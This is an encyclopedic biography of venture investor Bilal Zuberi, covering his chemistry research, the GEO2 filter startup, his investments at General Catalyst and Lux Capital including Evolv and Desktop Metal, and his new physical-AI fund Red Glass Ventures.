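# Bilal Zuberi: career from MIT chemistry to venture investing in AI and defense

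## Chemistry at MIT, a materials startup and General Catalyst, to 2013

Bilal Zuberi is a chemist turned venture investor. In 2025 he founded Red Glass Ventures, a firm in Menlo Park, California, that invests in very young companies applying artificial intelligence to machines, factories, vehicles and infrastructure. Before that he spent more than a decade at Lux Capital, a larger venture firm. These details come from Deep Tech Week's *Bilal Zuberi* and the Lemelson Foundation's *Bilal Zuberi*, short biographies of the kind a speaker or adviser usually supplies. Much of the public account of his career rests on similar pages.

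### How a venture firm works

A venture capital firm pools money from outside investors, mostly institutions, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. In 2023, on Building the Base, a podcast about defense and industry, Zuberi said these investors include endowments, pension funds and large family offices, which put a small part of their wealth into high-risk ventures that could bring high returns. He compared this to the old whaling voyages out of the Boston area, in which many crews never came back but those that did made their sponsors rich.

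General partners at a venture firm choose the investments and share in the profits. Principals and associates rank below them. They find companies, study them and help them after the deal, but usually don't have the final vote. The firm commonly keeps about a fifth of the profits and also charges its investors a yearly fee. People in the industry measure a firm's size by its assets under management, the total value of the money it invests for others.

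A startup raises money in rounds, selling new shares in each. Some investors come in at the formation stage, when the founders are still setting up the company. A seed round follows, then a Series A, a Series B and so on, usually for larger sums. In an invented example, a seed investor pays $2 million for a fifth of a company, which values the whole at $10 million. Two years later, a Series A investor pays $10 million for new shares that again make up a fifth, which values the company at $50 million. The new shares cut the seed investor's portion from 20% to 16%, but that 16% is now worth $8 million on paper, four times what the investor paid. The gain stays on paper until someone buys the startup or its shares start trading on a stock exchange.

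The lead investor in a round negotiates the price and often takes a seat on the board, which oversees the company. Directors can replace the chief executive, and they vote on budgets and any sale of the company. A board seat can therefore give an investor more influence than its stake alone would.

### From Karachi to a doctorate on soot and ice

Zuberi grew up in Karachi, Pakistan, and came to the United States in 1995 on a full scholarship. He earned a degree in chemistry from the College of Wooster in Ohio in 1998 and a doctorate in physical chemistry from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2003. His adviser was Mario Molina, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on how ozone forms and breaks down in the atmosphere. Zuberi told Building the Base that US research grants, some from the Air Force Research Laboratory, paid for his graduate training.

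Zuberi's doctoral thesis, *Microphysics of atmospheric aerosols*, addressed uncertainty about which airborne solids help ice form in clouds. Thin, high cirrus clouds form when tiny droplets of salt solution freeze. Such a droplet can stay liquid far below the normal freezing point because its water molecules have to fall into a crystal pattern by chance, which chemists call homogeneous nucleation. A solid grain inside the droplet can give the molecules a surface to build on, so that ice forms more easily, which is called heterogeneous nucleation. Without knowing which solids do this, scientists could not say with confidence how much human and natural dust alters clouds.

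He worked in the laboratory with particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across. In droplets of ammonium nitrate solution with no solid inside, ice formed only at high supersaturation. Standard thermodynamic models gave wrong values for the solution's water activity, a measure of how readily its water can freeze or evaporate. In droplets of ammonium sulfate solution, salt that had already crystallized could start ice formation under certain conditions, probably at defects on the crystals' surfaces. Mineral dust was an effective seed for ice, but neither fresh nor aged soot was. Later research has confirmed the importance of dust and identified feldspar as its most active mineral.

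Fresh soot repels water. Zuberi aged it artificially, either with ozone, ultraviolet light and hydroxyl radicals (highly reactive fragments of water molecules) in moist air, or with concentrated nitric acid. The treated soot attracted water. Existing cloud droplets can easily take up soot in this state, and at high supersaturation it can start new liquid droplets. This affects how long soot stays in the air, what reactions take place on it and how much sunlight it absorbs.

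After MIT, Zuberi worked as a management consultant at the Boston Consulting Group from September 2003 to May 2004, according to *Bilal Zuberi*, a biography published by Evolv, a security-screening company whose board he later joined. The Org's *Bilal Zuberi* adds a period as a visiting scientist at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. By Evolv's dates, he co-founded GEO2 Technologies in January 2004, while he was still a consultant.

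### GEO2 Technologies

GEO2, in Woburn, Massachusetts, developed ceramic filters to remove soot from diesel exhaust. The usual device is a wall-flow filter, a ceramic honeycomb of narrow parallel channels, each plugged at one end. Exhaust enters the open end of a channel and seeps through the porous walls into the channels next to it, leaving the soot behind. The walls resist the flow, and this backpressure makes the engine burn more fuel. A more porous wall lowers the backpressure but is ordinarily weaker.

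GEO2 made its filters from fibers instead of the standard ceramic powder. The patent application *Extruded porous substrate having inorganic bonds* (Zuberi, Lachenauer and colleagues, 2007) described mixing fibers with binders and additives and forcing the mixture through a die to form a substrate that is about 60% to 90% empty space. The company called the resulting mesh a cross-linked microstructure. *Advanced High Porosity Ceramic Honeycomb Wall Flow Filters* (Zuberi, Liu and colleagues, 2007), presented at a conference on diesel emissions that year, compared one such filter with products from the two established makers, Corning and NGK.

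| | GEO2 fiber filter | Corning cordierite | NGK silicon carbide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty space in the wall | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Average pore size (micrometers) | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Breaking strength when bent (megapascals) | 8.6 | 2.2 | 9.4 |

On these figures, GEO2 had kept nearly all the strength of silicon carbide in a much more open wall. But the company made the comparison itself, and the silicon carbide sample had a denser honeycomb. A longer technical paper the next year, *Advanced High Porosity Ceramic Honeycomb Wall Flow Filters* (Zuberi, Liu and colleagues, 2008), reported tests on flow rigs and running engines, some at independent laboratories. In those tests, the fiber filters caused a lower pressure drop than the powder-based ones. The open wall also left room for a heavy coating of catalyst, which GEO2 hoped would let a single part serve as both a soot filter and a catalytic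 converter.

Roush reported in *GEO2 Technologies Passes Clean-Diesel Filter Test* that the company's filters had passed the first phase of VERT, a certification test run by Swiss, Austrian and German authorities. According to GEO2, the filters caught 99.95% of the soot. The company also tested filters on small two-stroke engines, which burn oil with their fuel and smoke heavily. In *Reduction of Nano-Particle Emissions from Gasoline 2-stroke Engines* (2008), filters on a 50cc Piaggio scooter and a Homelite leaf blower cut particle emissions by more than 97%. The California Air Resources Board gave GEO2 $185,000 to work on vehicle applications, according to Xconomy's *GEO2 Wins California Grant*. GEO2 was one of three winners among 62 applicants.

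WGBH's *Bilal Zuberi*, a biography from those years, confirms that Zuberi was GEO2's vice president of product development. Rob Lachenauer was chief executive. The original idea came from Alward and DiChiara, who had applied for a patent on a fibrous filter, *Ceramic exhaust filter*, by 2003, before GEO2 existed. The company later acquired the rights, and Zuberi helped turn the idea into something that a factory could extrude and a carmaker could fit. TREA's *Bilal Zuberi*, a patent index, links him to 28 US patents that GEO2 obtained between 2007 and 2011. It displays his name on 18 of them and that of James Jenq Liu, a colleague, on most of the others. The Org's biography credits Zuberi with more than 30 patents and applications, which the index supports. GEO2 obtained all but one of the 28 after he had left, because patent offices take years to decide.

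### Why the filters did not make a business

In February 2008, GEO2 said in a press release on The Auto Channel (2008) that it worked directly with automakers and with ceramic and catalyst companies that sold products based on its technology. Zuberi later told Building the Base, "I wouldn't fund Bilal the entrepreneur as Bilal the VC." He said that the technology was good but the market was bad, and that he had failed to see how bad it was.

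Zuberi's explanation is based on how carmakers buy parts. Carmakers such as Ford and General Motors leave much of their innovation to large "tier one" suppliers, which deliver whole systems such as dashboards or drivetrains. These suppliers buy components from "tier two" companies such as GEO2. GEO2 could reach a carmaker only through a tier one supplier, which, he said, offered a cost-plus contract that paid what the part cost to make plus a small agreed margin. His example was a part that cost $3 to make and sold for $3.50, after $25 million of research.

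The trouble shows up in the unit economics, meaning what a company earns and spends on each unit it sells. An illustrative calculation with his numbers runs as follows:

- Each filter earns $3.50 and costs $3.00, which leaves 50 cents.
- To recover $25 million at 50 cents apiece, GEO2 must sell 50 million filters.
- To give investors three times that sum, it must sell 150 million.
- If GEO2 could charge $10 for the same filter, because of the fuel it saves, each sale would leave $7 and about 3.6 million sales would recover the research.

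Cost-plus pricing can also remove the reward for making the part more cheaply. If the margin is fixed at one sixth of the cost and GEO2's engineers cut the cost from $3.00 to $2.40, the price falls to $2.80 and the margin falls from 50 cents to 40. The company then needs 62.5 million sales instead of 50 million to earn the same total margin.

The $3 was probably shorthand, since a diesel filter for a car costs much more than that to make. With a manufacturing cost of $30 and a price of $35, the break-even point drops to 5 million filters, which is hard for a newcomer but not absurd. Either way, a buyer that pays only for manufacture does not cover the research. This is one founder's recollection about fifteen years later, with no contract or accounts to check it against. It also leaves out the collapse in car sales that began in 2008, which would have hurt any new supplier, whatever its terms.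 Zuberi has since drawn the same comparison with defense contractors, and he later overcame his reluctance to invest in automotive companies.

### Bio2 and the end of GEO2

Bio2 Technologies applied the fiber process to surgery, making porous implants that serve as a scaffold for new bone. Gust's *Bio2 Technologies* dates the company to August 2009. McBride's *Bio2 Technologies Grabs $1.1M* reported that Bio2 had licensed the cross-linked microstructure from GEO2, which was still pursuing the automotive market. The two companies shared an address in Woburn, and Bio2's head of legal affairs had built GEO2's patent portfolio. Zuberi had left GEO2 ten months before Bio2 began, and Gust does not list him among Bio2's team.

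Bio2 developed slowly. It raised $1.1 million in July 2010, according to Xconomy's *Bio2 Technologies Garners $1,100,000 New Funding Round* (2010), and in December 2014 it sought US clearance for a bone filler made of bioactive glass fiber (FDA, 2014). In 2019, when the company announced two new directors, its chief executive still spoke of a transition from development to commercial sales (Bio2 Technologies, 2019).

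It is less clear what became of GEO2. The company was still seeking patents in December 2010, when *Fiber Enhanced Porous Substrate* (Liu, 2011) was filed, and patents were issued in its name until November 2011. By September 2014, OpenEI's *GEO2 Technologies*, an entry in a public energy database, listed the company's status as "Unknown". On Building the Base, Zuberi spoke of "eventually selling the business" but named no buyer, price or date. The patents make an early sale of the technology unlikely, but they might not show a sale of the company's shares.

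### General Catalyst

Zuberi joined General Catalyst Partners in October 2008 and worked in its Boston office until May 2013. He has said that his experience at GEO2 led to the move. He told Building the Base that after hiring, firing, raising capital and selling a company, he realized that few people with technical backgrounds understood that cycle, and that venture capital would let him go through it repeatedly with others.

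He was a principal, so the partners above him would normally have made the final decisions. The biographies describe a larger role. Evolv credits him with leading the firm's investments in deep tech (companies whose product depends on new science or engineering), and the Lemelson Foundation credits him with building that practice over five years. Both sources are friendly to him, and the foundation's figure is rounded up from four years and seven months.

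When Zuberi joined Lux Capital in 2013, the firm's press release listed six companies he had worked with: Gridco Systems, Arc Energy, SunBorne, CleaResult, SynapDx and CyPhy Works. Most were in energy. Gridco made equipment to control voltage on local power lines, and CleaResult ran energy-saving programs for utilities. SynapDx was working on a blood test for autism. CyPhy Works, which built drones, was the only one of the six with an obvious military use, so defense was at most a small part of his work in these years. In the same press release, Gridco's founder and chief executive, Naimish Patel, whom Zuberi had backed, praised him as "widely networked".

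He also helped start an annual University Research and Entrepreneurship Symposium and Rough Draft Ventures, a fund in which university students lead investments in other students' companies, often when there is little to judge but the founders. The Org names him as a co-founder of the fund, and Lux's announcement credits him with co-founding a student-startup initiative at General Catalyst.

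## Lux Capital, 2013 to 2024: four investments and his board seats

In May 2013 Zuberi moved from Boston to join the Palo Alto office of Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that backs companies built on advances in science and engineering. Its founders say in Lux Capital's *Announcing Lux Ventures IX* that it started in 2000. When Zuberi joined, the firm had just begun to invest its $245 million third fund, mostly in companies at the founding, seed and early stages. His brief covered energy, technology and healthcare.

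Lux grew quickly while he was there. Marinova (2019) reported that in August 2019 it raised $500 million for early-stage companies and another $550 million for more mature ones. That brought the total it managed to more than $2.4 billion, according to Lux Capital's *Illuminating the Future*, and a single investment could range from $50,000 to $50 million. According to his Lemelson Foundation biography, Zuberi helped Lux reach more than $5 billion in assets under management by the time he left. Sidley (2026), a law firm that worked on Lux's ninth fund, put the total at over $7 billion in January 2026.

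He joined as a partner and later became a general partner, but the date of the promotion is unclear. He was still a "partner" when Josh Dorsey of Silicon Valley Bank interviewed him in November 2018. Applied Intuition's *Driving Transformation With Software and AI* (2024) lists him as "General Partner" by March 2024. The Lemelson biography lists 12 years as a general partner, which covers his whole time at the firm.

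In *Investing in frontier technology*, his 2018 interview with Dorsey, Zuberi said that Lux had invested in about 150 companies over 17 years. To check a startup's science, the firm asked chief executives and researchers at companies already in its portfolio, because they knew the partners well enough to be blunt. Zuberi said some founders who came to Lux did not realize that their ideas violated the second law of thermodynamics.

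His biography also credits him with leading more than 65 investments and serving on over 35 boards, both by his own count. In April 2024, Evolv (2024) named 17 other companies in which he had led Lux's investment, and adding those named in his other biographies brings the total to fewer than 30. Investors often leave small or failed investments off such lists, so the gap doesn't disprove his figure. Most of the 17 sell mainly to civilians. They include Ironclad (contract management software), Aurora Solar (solar design software) and Happiest Baby (a self-rocking bassinet). Saildrone and Applied Intuition have the clearest defense businesses.

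### Saildrone

Saildrone, in Alameda, California, builds and operates uncrewed sailing vessels that collect data at sea. The original model is 23 feet long and has a rigid wing instead of a cloth sail. Wind drives it at 3 to 5 knots, GPS guides it, and solar panels power more than 20 sensors that measure things such as water temperature, salinity, carbon dioxide and fish stocks. According to Lux Capital's *The Endless Immensity of the Sea*, it can work for more than six months without stopping. At 4 knots, it would cover about 17,000 nautical miles in six months. A crewed research ship costs far more to run, a satellite can't measure much below the surface, and a moored buoy stays in one place.

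Lux first invested in Saildrone in September 2016, as part of a $14 million Series A. Zuberi's biographies credit him with leading Lux's investment, which means he was the partner in charge of it inside the firm. Social Capital led the round itself, and Lux was one of two other participants (Saildrone, 2016). This distinction may also apply to the other investments his biographies say he led.

Lux invested again in a $60 million Series B in 2018. When it announced that round, it named the US agencies NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration as users, but no military customer, and wrote about climate, fisheries and weather forecasts. By the $100 million Series C in 2021, which Lux also joined, the emphasis had changed. Fenwick, Saildrone's law firm, listed "maritime domain awareness" (tracking ships and other activity at sea) first among the vessels' missions, ahead of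 seafloor mapping and science.

The US Navy's Fifth Fleet began operating Saildrone vessels around the Arabian Peninsula at about the start of 2022. Iranian ships briefly seized some of them that August and September. In October 2025 Lockheed Martin announced a $50 million investment in Saildrone and a plan to arm the company's larger vessels. Saildrone is now a dual-use company, selling to both civilian and military customers. Lux based its first two investments on a scientific product, and most of the military business came later.

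### Applied Intuition

Applied Intuition sells software to companies that develop self-driving vehicles. Its first product was a simulator, which lets engineers test changes to a car's driving software in situations too dangerous to test on a real street, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. A simulator feeds the driving software artificial sensor data from a virtual street, calculates how the car would move in response, and repeats the scene thousands of times with small changes in speed, light and position.

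Qasar Younis and Peter Ludwig, who had worked together at Google, founded the company in 2017. In 2013 they had considered building a self-driving car but decided only a carmaker or a technology giant could afford it, according to Contrary Research's *Applied Intuition*. After General Motors bought the self-driving startup Cruise in 2016, they chose instead to sell tools to all the companies competing to build self-driving cars.

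Zuberi reportedly avoided automotive companies after GEO2, then reconsidered for Applied Intuition. He did not tell that story when he interviewed the company's two founders in spring 2024 for the Lux podcast episode *How Applied Intuition used the Valley's hardest lessons to upgrade automotive*, so his reasons have to be inferred.

One likely reason is that the founders knew the industry. Younis had worked at General Motors and the parts supplier Bosch, and Ludwig's father and grandfather had both worked at General Motors. The business also doesn't depend on larger suppliers and their cost-plus contracts, as GEO2 did. Lux Capital's *Re-investing in Applied Intuition to accelerate autonomous vehicle development* lists carmakers, their suppliers, trucking and mining companies, and regulators among its customers. They use its software while they are still developing a vehicle, and an extra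 copy costs almost nothing to make. By 2024 the company had for several years brought in more cash than it spent. On the podcast, Younis said founders can do everything right and still fail because the market is bad, which is close to Zuberi's explanation of GEO2.

Lux invested when Applied Intuition was starting out and again in its $40 million Series B in 2019. Zuberi co-led the Series E in March 2024, which raised $250 million and valued the company at $6 billion. He sat on its board with Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, Mike Maples of Floodgate and Hemant Taneja, a former colleague at General Catalyst. Ludwig said the founders could describe a difficult situation to these directors and immediately hear how other companies had handled something similar.

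The company started with carmakers and later moved into trucking, construction, mining and defense. On the podcast, Zuberi said it had a "big business" in defense and worked with the "primes", the large contractors that sell directly to the Pentagon and that many people in Silicon Valley look down on. Younis said its customers included both the primes and newer rivals. Neither said how much of the company's revenue came from defense. In 2025 it expanded its defense business by buying EpiSci, which develops autonomy software for military aircraft and drones.

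Investors valued Applied Intuition at $15 billion in June 2025, the most recent figure in Sacra's *Applied Intuition*. That was two and a half times its valuation in the previous round, which Zuberi had co-led 15 months earlier. Of the $600 million in the June 2025 deal, about $200 million went to the company and about $400 million to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Such sales let early investors cash in part of their gains while the company is still private.

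### Evolv and the Federal Trade Commission

Evolv, in Waltham, Massachusetts, makes weapons scanners for the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. Visitors walk between two posts without stopping or emptying their pockets. Sensors detect how objects disturb an electromagnetic field, and AI software estimates whether the pattern looks more like a weapon or a harmless item such as keys.

Michael Ellenbogen and Anil Chitkara founded Evolv in July 2013, two months after Zuberi joined Lux. When Zuberi left the board in February 2026, Evolv (2026) described him as one of its first venture investors, and its chair thanked him for 13 years of service, which puts the start of his involvement at about 2013.

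Evolv went public in July 2021 by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a shell company that sells shares to the public and then looks for a private business to take over its listing through a merger. Zuberi became a director of the listed company at the time of the merger.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, accused Evolv of making false claims about its scanners. According to the FTC, Evolv had advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labor costs by 70%. School systems made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 schools used them.

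The complaint included an incident from October 2022, in which a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school and used to stab a student. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. With any detector of this kind, a setting that catches more knives will also flag more laptops, binders and water bottles. If half of 1,000 students set off an alarm every morning, staff have 500 bags to search, and the scanner loses much of its advantage over an ordinary metal detector. Evolv advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand.

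The agency announced a settlement together with the complaint. Evolv agreed not to make unsupported claims about its products and to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. A federal court approved the order on December 6, 2024. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. Ellenbogen, then interim chief executive, replied that the inquiry concerned past marketing language and not the system's value for security.

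Zuberi was on Evolv's board when the schools signed those contracts and when the company settled. Evolv's 2024 filing lists him as a director from July 2021, with a term running to the 2025 annual meeting, and Evolv's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives February 10, 2026 as the date of his resignation. The FTC acted against the company and mentioned no individual director in its announcement.

In October 2024, Evolv disclosed that it had recorded some revenue too early or incorrectly between the second quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2024. Some sales had included side terms outside the written contract. Shareholders filed derivative suits on the company's behalf against directors and executives over the accounting and the marketing. The defendants deny any wrongdoing.

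Evolv's *Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement* (2026) describes a deal in which the company would tighten its oversight of marketing and accounting, and its insurers would pay the shareholders' lawyers up to $1.275 million. The court scheduled a hearing for October 21, 2026. The notice refers to the individual defendants as a group and does not mention Zuberi. He was not among the members Evolv listed in April 2024 for the board's audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts.

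Evolv attributed his resignation to "other endeavors" and said he had no disagreement with the board or management. The company still trades on Nasdaq in 2026 and says it has scanned more than two billion people since 2019.

### Desktop Metal

Desktop Metal, in Burlington, Massachusetts, made 3D printers for metal parts and sold them to manufacturers. In its main method, binder jetting, a machine spreads a thin layer of metal powder, prints glue where the part should be solid, and repeats. A furnace then fuses the fragile result into solid metal. The company hoped this would be fast enough for mass production at a time when most 3D printing was still used for prototypes and small batches.

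Zuberi led Lux's investment in Desktop Metal while the company was private, and Lux named it among its holdings in August 2019. In December 2020, Desktop Metal merged with a SPAC in a deal that valued it at $2.5 billion and raised $580 million, according to ElevenFlo's *Desktop Metal*. Zuberi joined the public company's board and audit committee that month and still held both positions in April 2024.

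By then the company was spending far more than it earned. Nano Dimension, an Israeli maker of 3D printers, agreed to buy it in July 2024 but delayed the purchase after new directors took control of Nano's board. Desktop Metal sued in Delaware, and the court ordered Nano to complete the deal. Nano did so on April 2, 2025, paying $179.3 million, about 93% less than Desktop Metal's valuation at its listing.

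Desktop Metal filed for bankruptcy on July 28, 2025, 117 days later. A prospective buyer had withdrawn four days before, citing how quickly the company was using up cash, and the company did not have enough money left to pay employees. Its debts exceeded $138 million, including about $29 million owed to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. An affiliate of the investment firm Anzu Partners bought subsidiaries in Germany, Italy and Japan for $10 million, and the core assets sold for $7 million.

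Nano blamed the debts on decisions by Desktop Metal's "prior management", in an announcement quoted in Fabbaloo's *Nano Dimension Confirms Desktop Metal Bankruptcy, Ending Struggling 3D Printing Venture* (2025). That would cover the years when Zuberi was a director. But Nano had fought to avoid the purchase, and it had its own conduct to defend because Desktop Metal failed under its ownership. The bankruptcy also doesn't show that Lux lost money. An early investor could have made a large profit by selling soon after the listing, while one that held its shares until 2025 would have lost most of what they were worth at the listing.

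### Board seats, past and current

In 2018 Zuberi told Dorsey that as a young investor he had been thrilled to get a board seat, but "Now I'm like, I don't want a board seat." He explained that a director takes on the company's problems, such as founders who fight or an employee who threatens to sue. He still took many seats, and it is hard to tell from the public record which ones he holds now. Securities filings show this for listed companies, but private companies don't have to announce a director's departure, and online directories often keep old entries.

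| Company | Status in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Past | Resigned February 10, 2026, according to a securities filing |
| Desktop Metal | Past | Director from December 2020; the company went bankrupt in 2025 |
| Kinetic Automation (car repair technology) | Current | Kinetic listed him as a board member in July 2026 |
| Applied Intuition | Unconfirmed | On the board in spring 2024; directories still list him |
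| Saildrone | Unconfirmed | Directory listings only |
| Zededa, OpenSpace, Fiddler, Ironclad, Cloaked, Tendo, Lumafield, Nominal, Frontera | Unconfirmed | Directory listings only |

The directories contain clear mistakes. The Org still lists him as a member of Evolv's board and a general partner at Lux, although Lux now lists him among its advisers as a "Venture Partner". Signal, a directory of investors, lists him as "Co-founder & VP Product Development" of AirMap, which manages air traffic for drones, but an older biography from Evolv includes AirMap among the investments he led for Lux. Signal gives the same title for his job at GEO2 a few lines down, so someone probably copied it to the wrong company.

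## Red Glass Ventures and his present role

### Leaving Lux

Zuberi's plan to leave Lux became public on December 11, 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Lux Capital General Partner Zuberi Leaves to Launch New Firm* (2024) cited an unnamed person familiar with the plan, who said he would raise money to back early-stage founders developing AI with direct real-world uses. The report contrasted this with the best-known AI companies, whose products deal mostly with text and images. Zuberi announced the move himself that month. According to an unsigned Yespress profile, he wrote that he was leaving with Lux's blessing to work with "visionary founders" at the earliest stages.

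Lux then made him a venture partner. The title's meaning varies, but venture partners usually work part time, introducing startups to the firm or advising companies it already owns shares in. Most have no vote on investments and share only in the profits from deals they worked on. The role can make it easier for a departing general partner to stay on the boards of companies he backed. Zuberi remained on Evolv's board for more than a year after the announcement.

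Zuberi is probably no longer a venture partner at Lux. In May 2025, Lux's page about him called him a venture partner and referred to his "former role" as a general partner. But on August 30, 2026, Lux Capital's *Meet the people behind lux* listed ten venture partners, including the firm's co-founder Robert Paull and the former US diplomat Brett McGurk, but not Zuberi, so the page about him is probably out of date. Lux gives no date or reason for the change.

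Lux's size may have been one reason Zuberi left. On *Deployed*, a podcast from the robotics company Cobot, he and the host, Brad Porter, discussed why "the smartest money" is leaving very large venture funds. The usual argument against such funds is that their size makes high returns harder to achieve. Lux raised $1.5 billion for its ninth fund in January 2026. To return three times that amount while owning 15% of each company at the time of a sale or listing, the fund would need companies worth $30 billion in total. A hypothetical $50 million fund with the same stakes and target would need only $1 billion, so a single good company could be enough.

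### A firm with one partner

Red Glass Ventures dates from 2025. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2025) for Red Glass Management, LLC, a Delaware company, lists its business as managing investments. Zuberi signed the form on January 14, 2025, five weeks after the Bloomberg report, and listed no other manager or member. Venture firms normally keep the management company, which pays the staff and collects the fees, separate from the fund that holds the investors' money. The form shows that Zuberi had set up the management company, but he may not yet have raised a fund.

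FINTRX's *RED GLASS MANAGEMENT, LLC*, a data company's summary of US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) records, gives September 15, 2025 as the date Red Glass registered with the SEC. Red Glass has a single owner and runs pooled investment funds. "Registered" may only mean that it filed as an exempt reporting adviser, which is how FINTRX classes the similar firms it lists nearby. An adviser that manages only venture capital funds can skip full registration but must file a shorter report within 60 days of starting to use the exemption. If Red Glass filed on time, it began managing its first fund in the summer of 2025.

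Neither these records nor Zuberi's biographies give the size of the fund. Exempt advisers have to report each fund's gross assets to the SEC, so a figure may be on file there.

The number of staff is also unknown. Private Equity International's *Red Glass Ventures*, a directory entry, lists Zuberi as the only contact. FINTRX also lists one contact, a managing director named Muhammad Zuberi, who is presumably the same person. His biographies call him founder and managing partner, and none mentions a co-founder.

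He therefore seems to be a solo general partner, someone who makes all of a firm's investment decisions alone. He can commit to a founder within a day because he has no colleagues to persuade, but he also has no partner to talk him out of a bad deal. The fund's investors depend on one person staying healthy and interested. For this reason, investors often ask for a "key person" clause, which stops new investments if the named partner stops working on the fund.

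Red Glass invests from the formation stage through Series A, according to the Lemelson Foundation. Deep Tech Week lists ten sectors for the firm: infrastructure, autonomy, robotics, manufacturing, automotive, construction, defense, national security, health and energy.

### The argument for AI in the physical world

Zuberi expects the next major group of technology companies to apply AI to factories, vehicles, supply chains, energy systems and defense. He has argued this in interviews and in essays such as *The Next $10 Trillion Opportunity* and *Tech + AI to Transform the Physical World*. Post Money, a podcast hosted by the venture investor Nilanjana Bhowmik, describes this view as the idea he is known for. It is also the pitch for his fund, so he has a financial interest in others believing it.

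In an interview with MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), Zuberi said that as machine intelligence gets cheaper, companies can build more of it into physical products and industrial systems. For example, a factory that makes 10,000 welds a day might want software to check a photograph of each one. The checks would cost $10,000 a day at $1 a photograph, more than most factories would pay, but $10 a day at a tenth of a cent.

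Cheap intelligence then lets machines perceive and act. A traditional factory robot repeats a fixed sequence of movements, so it misses a part that lies an inch out of place. A robot with a camera and trained software can find the part and adjust its grip. This matters most for products made in small batches, because reprogramming a traditional robot for a few hundred units can cost more than paying people to do the work.

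Machines that perceive can also improve with use. Each one collects data on what it saw, what it did and whether that worked, and its maker can use the data to train better software for all of them. Zuberi thinks this can protect a company from new competitors, which would start without the data.

He also sees more room for growth here than in office software. On *Deployed* he argued that the market for business software is smaller than most people think, while the physical world has "stayed dumb for decades". Demand for energy comes from data centers, electric cars and new factories, and his answer, in a 2024 Axios interview quoted by Yespress, was to "develop more power".

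The last step, from better machines to new companies, is the hardest to establish. Established manufacturers can use cheaper AI too, and they already have factories, customers and years of data. Zuberi answers that a small, focused team learns and ships products faster than a large company, and that few companies can bring together all the specialists they need. His own companies offer mixed evidence for this. GEO2 had a good filter but no direct route to carmakers. Applied Intuition did much better, but it sells tools to established carmakers rather than trying to replace them.

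### The cost and slowness of hardware

Investors who doubt the argument often point out that hardware takes more time and money than software. A guest on *The Deep Tech Renaissance*, a podcast episode from the Institute for Security and Technology, said deep tech companies are hard to scale quickly "because it costs more money". The guest wanted to invest only once the underlying components were mature.

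For robots, some of those components are not mature yet. In *The Long Horizon of Robotics with MIT CSAIL Professor Leslie Kaelbling*, Woods (2025) said that making tea in a stranger's house, which most people could do after some searching, was "almost impossible" for the robots of the time. Daniela Rus, the director of CSAIL, said in Automated's *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026) that humanoid robots were exciting but not ready for general use. Rus agrees with Zuberi that AI needs to move into the physical world, so they may differ only on how soon. A factory is easier for a robot than a kitchen because its owner decides where everything goes, so the tea example counts more against household robots than against industrial ones.

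Zuberi, who wrote an essay called *Hardware Is Not Software Wrapped in Plastic*, thinks hardware is hard because a company has to get its software, engineering, supply chain, manufacturing and quality control right all at once. He argues that this difficulty protects the companies that overcome it, because competitors can't easily copy years of practice in making a product reliably, even if they can read its patents. He also advises founders to find out early whether customers will pay, and to be ready to change the product if they won't.

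Desktop Metal weakens the first part of this reply, because it spent years on a difficult manufacturing process and still went bankrupt. A difficult process can keep competitors out without attracting customers. The advice to test demand early is stronger, and it fits Zuberi's account of what went wrong at GEO2.

Slow development is a particular problem for a small fund that invests early. Suppose such a fund buys 20% of a company at formation and can't afford to buy more later. If new shares make up a fifth of the company after each later round, the fund's stake falls to 12.8% after two rounds and to about 6.6% after five. A hardware company that needs five rounds has to become almost twice as valuable as a software company that needs two to give the fund the same return, and the fund will probably wait longer for it.

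### Nominal

Nominal sells software that engineers use when they test hardware. In a rocket engine test, for example, 500 sensors recording temperature, pressure and vibration 1,000 times a second would produce 300 million readings in ten minutes. Engineers have to line up the readings in time, compare them with earlier tests and find when something went wrong. Nominal doesn't have to build the hardware, so it avoids most of the costs described above.

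Zuberi first backed Nominal while at Lux, which lists it among the investments he led. Signal's *Investing Profile* dates the company's $8 million seed round to April 2024 and its $75 million Series B to June 2025. NeuronFeed's *Red Glass Ventures* lists an $80 million round on March 5, 2026, with Red Glass among the investors, and also calls it a Series B. The 2026 round may have been an extension of the earlier one, or NeuronFeed may have mislabeled it.

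On either reading, this was an unusual investment for a firm that says it invests no later than Series A. NeuronFeed values Nominal at $1 billion or more, so a hypothetical $2 million investment would buy at most 0.2% of the company. Zuberi may have wanted his new firm to own part of a company he already knew well, since the shares he had bought for Lux belong to Lux's funds.

Nominal probably has military customers, but neither directory confirms it. Makers of military drones and aircraft have to test them much as civilian manufacturers do. Signal also lists Trae Stephens of the venture firm Founders Fund as a co-investor, and Stephens co-founded the weapons company Anduril.

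### Foundry Robotics

Foundry Robotics is closer to the kind of company Red Glass says it looks for. It raised $19 million in seed funding from investors including Khosla Ventures, Hanabi Capital, Red Glass and Zero Shot Fund, according to Remix Reality's *Foundry Robotics Raises $19 Million to Build AI-First Robotics for Manufacturing* (April 10, 2026). The company had more than 20 people, including some from Tesla, the rocket company Blue Origin and the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory.

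Foundry is a contract manufacturer that concentrates on assembling products to other companies' designs. Its customers pay for assembled goods and don't have to buy or program robots. Foundry has to pay for the robots and factory space itself, often before orders arrive, so it is much more exposed than Nominal to hardware costs.

Foundry's profits will depend heavily on how it charges. If it charges a fixed price per device, it keeps whatever its robots save on labor, but under a cost-plus contract like GEO2's, most of the saving goes to the customer.

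Foundry calls itself "dual-use", but Remix Reality named no military customer, and a company at the seed stage may not have one yet.

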